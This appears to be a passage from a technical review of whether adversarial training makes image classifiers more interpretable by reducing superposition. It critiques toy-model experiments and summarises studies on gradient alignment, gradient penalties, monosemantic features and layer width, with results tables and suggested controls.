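The attack's L2 limit was a tenth of the average input's length. In Elimadi's data, a feature is active only when a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds the sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.88, an active strong feature therefore has a value between about 5.3 and 6, and an active weak one between 0.18 and 0.2. An input has 3.6 active strong features on average and a length of about 10, so the attack's limit is about 1. That is five times the largest value a weak feature can have, and nearly twice the combined length of all the weak features in a typical input (about 0.55).

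The model has no good way to protect such weak features. A negative bias before the ReLU can block a push of 1 and still let a strong feature through, because the strong feature's value is above 5. On a weak feature, any bias that blocks the same push also blocks the feature itself. Ignoring the weak features also adds little to the error, because a strong feature is 30 times as large as a weak one and squared error therefore makes it 900 times as important.

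The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can make a model drop features much smaller than the attack, but not that it makes a model drop features that are fragile for other reasons, such as overlap with their neighbours. Elimadi acknowledges that these toy features only approximate the ones in a classifier, since the model reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict. A better test would vary the features' strength gradually from 0.2 to 6. If the model also dropped features much larger than the attack, interference would be a more likely reason.

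The count for the standard model may also be misleading. A feature with a length just above Elimadi's threshold of 0.01 contributes only about 0.01² = 0.0001 of its value to its own reconstruction, because the model encodes and decodes with the same weights. All 100 features could therefore pass the threshold even if the model barely reconstructed most of them.

In Elimadi's earlier toy experiment, robust models also dropped more features. All 100 features had the same strength and frequency, so the data did not contain the difference between robust and non-robust features that Elimadi uses to explain this result. The result fits better with the simpler idea that an attack makes overlap more harmful, so the model keeps fewer features of any kind.

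The paper's printed formula for interference also contains an error. The weight matrix W has 20 rows, one for each dimension, and 100 columns, one for each feature. Elimadi calculates WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares the dimensions with one another. The overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. For example, if two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). WWᵀ is then the single number 2, which contains no information about overlap, while WᵀW has the correct overlap of −1 off its diagonal.

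The paper then compares the average interference of kept and dropped features, which is impossible with only 20 values for 100 features. Elimadi's code may have used the correct matrix, but the paper prints only the code that generates the data. Even with the correct matrix, Elimadi adds up each feature's overlaps with their signs, so a feature with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 would appear to have no interference. The claim that adversarial training keeps the features with the least harmful overlaps is therefore much less secure than the count of dropped features.

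### Predictions of the three accounts

All three accounts predict clearer gradients, so natural exemplars and feature counts are better for telling them apart. The table shows each change separately, although a real network could drop some features, replace others and purify the rest. The predictions for SAE error assume the same L0, standardised activations and equally strong correlations between neurons.

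| Measurement | Fewer features | Different features | Purified weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Less speckle, because there is less interference | More shapes and coarse detail, because the model ignores fragile patterns | Less speckle, with the same main patterns |
| Natural exemplars | Fewer themes per neuron, if the remaining features line up with neurons | Different themes, but not necessarily fewer per neuron | Almost no change |
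| SAE error | Lower | Higher or lower, depending on the new features | Little change, or slightly lower |
| Number of features | Lower | Higher, lower or unchanged, depending on how many features the model replaces | Unchanged |

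## Does making a model more interpretable also make it robust?

If reduced superposition explains why robust models are easier to interpret, then reducing superposition directly should make a standard model both more robust and easier to interpret, without adversarial training. Nobody has done this in a real image classifier. Researchers have instead trained models to have recognisable gradients or monosemantic neurons and then measured their robustness. These experiments change interpretability rather than superposition, its proposed cause. If a model becomes robust, the new training target may have reduced superposition, or the changed gradients may have improved robustness directly.

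### Training gradients to match a target

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them a single perturbed image. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))]

Here fₜ is the score for class t, g(x, t) is a target for that score's gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its target. The sum covers every class, so the model learns how an image would have to change to look like each one.

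Nobody knows the correct gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the image x towards a representative r of the class, so that g = r − x. The representative was an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all of them, or the image most similar to x in a small sample of them. The fourth substitute was an estimate of the best possible classifier's gradient, described earlier. A diffusion model supplied its two parts, one for images of class t and one for images in general. The estimates used a moderate amount of noise, because the two parts are almost identical when there is very little noise and depend little on the particular image when there is a lot of noise.

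A method that trains gradients could mislead gradient-based attacks without making the model robust. Ganz and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that needs only the model's outputs. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
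| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to a similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment alone therefore gave most of the L2 robustness of adversarial training, though it lowered clean accuracy more. It did better than adversarial training in settings where adversarial training struggles. With a vision transformer trained from scratch, the diffusion targets gave 61.0% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 43.0% for L2 adversarial training. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, the figures were 66.0% and 46.0%. Some of the transformer's gain may be a general benefit of regularisation, since its clean accuracy also rose, from 80.5% to 85.8%.

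Alignment also improved robustness when combined with adversarial training. It raised the L2-trained network's accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% under L2 attacks and from 19.6% to 23.5% under L∞ attacks, which the network had not been trained against. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's predictions, accuracy under L∞ attacks rose from 43.5% to 45.8%.

The content of the target seems to matter only somewhat. The diffusion targets clearly worked best, but one arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class average and better than a similar image.

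In a smaller experiment, the data were pairs of numbers on the line x₂ = 2x₁, with three clusters from each class alternating along it. Under attack, a standard network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a network with aligned gradients kept 75.5%. A person can't recognise anything in a pair of numbers, so "aligned" here can only mean that the gradient runs along the line. The network had 32 hidden neurons for six clusters, so it had no obvious need for superposition. This result fits the off-manifold account more naturally.

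### Direction or length?

Raising the cosine between the gradient and the target direction can also shorten the gradient, although Ganz and colleagues present their method as an alternative to penalising length because the cosine doesn't depend on it. Suppose that classifying images correctly requires a sensitivity of a along the target direction. If the gradient makes an angle θ with that direction, its length is a / cos θ. Raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.5 then cuts the length from 20a to 2a, which reduces the effect of the worst small L2 attack. The gradient that ran along the surface was also the shorter one in the earlier two-pixel models.

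Penalising the length of the gradient can also change its direction. Ganz and colleagues wrote that earlier methods based on this kind of penalty did not produce aligned gradients, but Srinivas and colleagues obtained them on CIFAR-10 with such a penalty.

Those earlier methods had given limited robustness on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) traced much of the problem to the ReLU. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between its linear regions, so a penalty on the gradient is hard to optimise. When they trained a ResNet-50 with such a penalty, its accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 4/255 was 6.8% with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs, which are smooth. With adversarial training, the choice hardly mattered, as accuracy was 31.6% with ReLUs and 32.6% with GELUs.

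They then trained a Swin Transformer, which already uses smooth activation functions, on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. In a separate experiment without this penalty, they trained the gradients of class scores to line up with the edges in each photograph. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between the model's saliency maps and these edges, both on logarithmic scales.

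| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L∞, ε = 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.56 |

The length penalty gave 92% of the robustness of adversarial training and the same correlation between gradients and edges, using about 60% of the compute. Shorter gradients are therefore enough to produce most of the robustness and the correlation. Aligning the gradients with edges gave the highest correlation but much less robustness, so robustness does not depend only on how closely the gradients match edges.

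Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the edge experiment as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the edge map is the same whichever class's gradient is being trained, so it contains no information about what distinguishes the classes. An attack has to change the difference between class scores. If the gradients of two scores both follow the edges and have lengths of 1.0 and 1.1, their difference has a length of only 0.1, compared with about 1.5 if they were perpendicular. Aligning all the gradients with one pattern could therefore make attacks harder even if the pattern meant nothing.

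A network could also satisfy the edge target without becoming more robust, by adding the same edge-sensitive quantity to every class score. The added quantity wouldn't change any prediction and would cancel out of the loss gradient. The network may have partly done this, because its loss gradient correlated with the edges at only 0.39, compared with 0.57 for the adversarially trained model.

A useful control would be to train models so that their gradients match patterns that are as smooth as edges or diffusion targets but unrelated to the image. If these models were equally robust, smoothness would be a better explanation than perceptual alignment. It would also help to run SAEs on the Swin Transformer trained with the length penalty, because it became robust without adversarial examples. If reconstruction error dropped there too, that would suggest that the drop in adversarially trained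 models comes with robustness in general rather than with training on attacks.

### Monosemantic neurons and ordinary noise

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang, Cui and colleagues made features more monosemantic and tested whether this improved several kinds of robustness, though none of their tests used adversarial attacks.

They began with ResNet-18s trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network, without labels, to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same photograph. They obtained more monosemantic features either by adding an SAE after training or by using non-negative contrastive learning, which replaces negative outputs with zero during training. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features.

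With correct labels, the three sets of features gave nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with the original features, 45.9% with the SAE features and 48.1% with the non-negative features. The classifier can still learn from these labels because the correct label is still the most common one within each class, appearing on 10% of the images, while each wrong label appears on about 0.9%.

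The monosemantic features also did better on sketches, stylised pictures and images with random noise. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks on a tenth of the labelled images. The non-negative version was less accurate on the training images but up to 3.9 percentage points more accurate on new ones, which suggests that it overfitted less.

Resistance to random noise is a much weaker property than resistance to attacks. If a linear classifier scores images by w · x, random noise of length L typically changes the score by about L‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. An attack of the same length changes it by L‖w‖. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the attack changes the score almost 400 times as much as the noise typically does.

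It is also unclear whether the monosemantic features had less superposition. The SAE had 2,048 entries for 2,048 outputs, so it couldn't have given every feature its own entry if there were more features than outputs. Non-negative training may mainly line features up with neurons. Ordinary contrastive learning depends only on dot products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs leaves the loss unchanged. Setting negative values to zero means this is no longer true. But a rotation alone wouldn't change what an ordinary linear classifier can learn, so the gains probably also depend on the features being sparse.

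Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on two features, x₁ and x₂, where the label is 1 when x₁ is larger than x₂. A monosemantic neuron represents x₁ and a polysemantic one represents x₁ − x₂. To score how well a neuron separates the classes, they divide the distance between the class averages by the product of the classes' standard deviations. The polysemantic neuron scores higher when the labels are correct (10.2 against 6.2), but the monosemantic one scores higher when at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

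Doubling a neuron's activations halves this measure, even though a linear classifier could separate the classes equally well. If we square the distance to remove this dependence on scale, the polysemantic neuron still separates the classes better with 25% wrong labels (0.78 against 0.43). Since x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the label is 1, a threshold at zero always gives the right answer. It remains the best threshold as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The theory therefore doesn't explain the experimental results.

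Some evidence from adversarial attacks suggests that sparse features improve robustness. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared small networks that received images processed by either principal component analysis or a sparse version of it, in which each component uses only some of the pixels. The sparse version was more robust to attacks, whether or not the attacker could see inside the model, and its accuracy on clean images remained competitive. The paper's explanation, which doesn't involve superposition, is that sparse components reduce the largest change a perturbation can cause. For a linear classifier with weights w on components P, an L∞ attack changes the score by at most ε‖Pᵀw‖₁, and this bound tends to be smaller when P has many zeros.

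### Does crowding explain the link?

Many methods developed for either robustness or interpretability improve both. Training models to have clearer saliency maps can make them more robust, adversarial training makes saliency maps clearer, and lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, reportedly helps with both. This suggests that the two properties have something in common, but the common factor could be regularisation in general, or standard models' reliance on patterns that are both fragile and hard for people to recognise.

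In a linear toy model, having more features doesn't by itself make a network more vulnerable. If each feature has its own dimension at right angles to the others, an attack of length 0.1 changes the rebuilt features by a total length of 0.1, whether there are ten features or 1,000. This weakens one objection to superposition as the common cause, which is that more features may make a network more vulnerable simply by giving an attacker more to work with. The objection is stronger for real classifiers, where the additional features may be fragile patterns in the images themselves.

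Another objection, that features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights, applies to ordinary networks but not, as explained earlier, to the original toy models. Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each feature that doesn't depend on scale:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction with length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has a D of 1, and two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions have a D of ½ each. This measure broadly agrees with features per dimension. It would also be a better way to compare standard and robust toy models, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

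Comparing networks of different shapes could test whether superposition makes models less robust. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with similar performance and the same number of parameters. This counts against the superposition account only if the narrow layers have more superposition, which depends on how features are spread across layers. Suppose one network has four layers of 300 neurons and another has 12 layers of 100. If every layer must carry the same 300 features, the narrow layers have three features per neuron and the wide ones have one. If each narrow layer instead carries a different 100 features, both networks have one feature per neuron. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require measuring the features in each layer.

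### Why nobody has changed superposition alone

An experimenter can remove superposition only by making a layer wider or having it represent fewer features. A wider layer gives the network more capacity, and representing fewer features may leave it with less information about the images. Widening may not reduce superposition, because the network can use the added width to represent new features, as adversarially trained networks did in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

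Stevinson and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had between two and ten dimensions. The directions for the ten classes must overlap heavily in two dimensions but can all be at right angles in ten.

For each successful attack, the researchers measured how far the perturbation pushed each class score and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the class the attack produced because including them would have raised the correlation automatically.

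| | Narrowest layer | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: dimensions | 2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10: correlation with predicted pattern | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100: dimensions | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100: correlation with predicted pattern | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | 66.3% | 70.2% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is hard to interpret because the narrow layer also made the network much less accurate. Accuracy changed far less on CIFAR-100, and the correlation still fell by almost half as the layer widened. Attacks therefore seem to follow the overlaps between classes when there are any.

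However, this correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Attacks on the real classifiers still worked when every class could have its own dimension, whereas Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts on the synthetic version of the task once each class had its own dimension. The real classifiers must have had some other weakness, possibly including superposition in earlier layers, because the experiment changed only the last layer. Shi and colleagues add that changing the width relative to the number of classes tests the proposed mechanism, but doesn't show what would happen if a layer of fixed width kept all its features without interference, which no layer can do.

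An experimenter could change only which features overlap, keeping the width and the number of features fixed. Gorton and Lewis's toy models suggest that this would affect robustness, but the researchers had no way to do it in a real network. In August 2026, Elimadi still listed testing the idea on real models as future work.

### Activation functions and shared dictionaries

Some activation functions, such as the softmax linear unit (SoLU) that Elhage et al. proposed in 2022, discourage a network from spreading a feature over many neurons. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value, computed over the whole layer. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same norm, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The network can therefore send a stronger signal by giving a feature its own neuron.

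No one appears to have tested an image classifier with these units against adversarial attacks, and the result would be hard to interpret. The network could still hold additional features in superposition at low strength. Changing the activation function also changes how smooth the network is, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed can matter a lot when training penalises gradients. A fair comparison would need a control activation function that is equally smooth but doesn't encourage features to occupy separate neurons.

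A dictionary trained jointly on a standard and a robust model would be a way to measure the difference between them. It would turn the activations of both models for the same image into one list of entries z, and then rebuild each model's activations separately:

ĥ_standard = D_standard z

ĥ_robust = D_robust z

Each entry would have one direction in each model. If an entry's direction had almost no length in the robust model, that model had probably dropped the feature. If both directions were long, researchers could check whether the feature overlapped less with others in the robust model. These comparisons would help distinguish dropping features from replacing or purifying them.

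An SAE trained on a standard model may not work on the robust model, though reusing it would be simpler. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and then applied it to a version of the encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. The SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained in the original encoder and 128% in the fine-tuned one, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Adversarial training could change a network's activations just as much. Morelli and colleagues then penalised changes that the SAE couldn't describe, which kept the model accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images but was not a defence against adversarial attacks.

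With a joint dictionary, researchers could also remove the features that the robust model lacks from the standard model, then measure the standard model's robustness. As a control, they could remove an equal number of shared features, chosen to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. If only the first removal made the model more robust, the features removed in that test would be a likely cause of its vulnerability. If the remaining features also became harder to attack, interference would be a more likely explanation than the removed features' own fragility. No one appears to have trained a joint dictionary on a standard and a robust image classifier.
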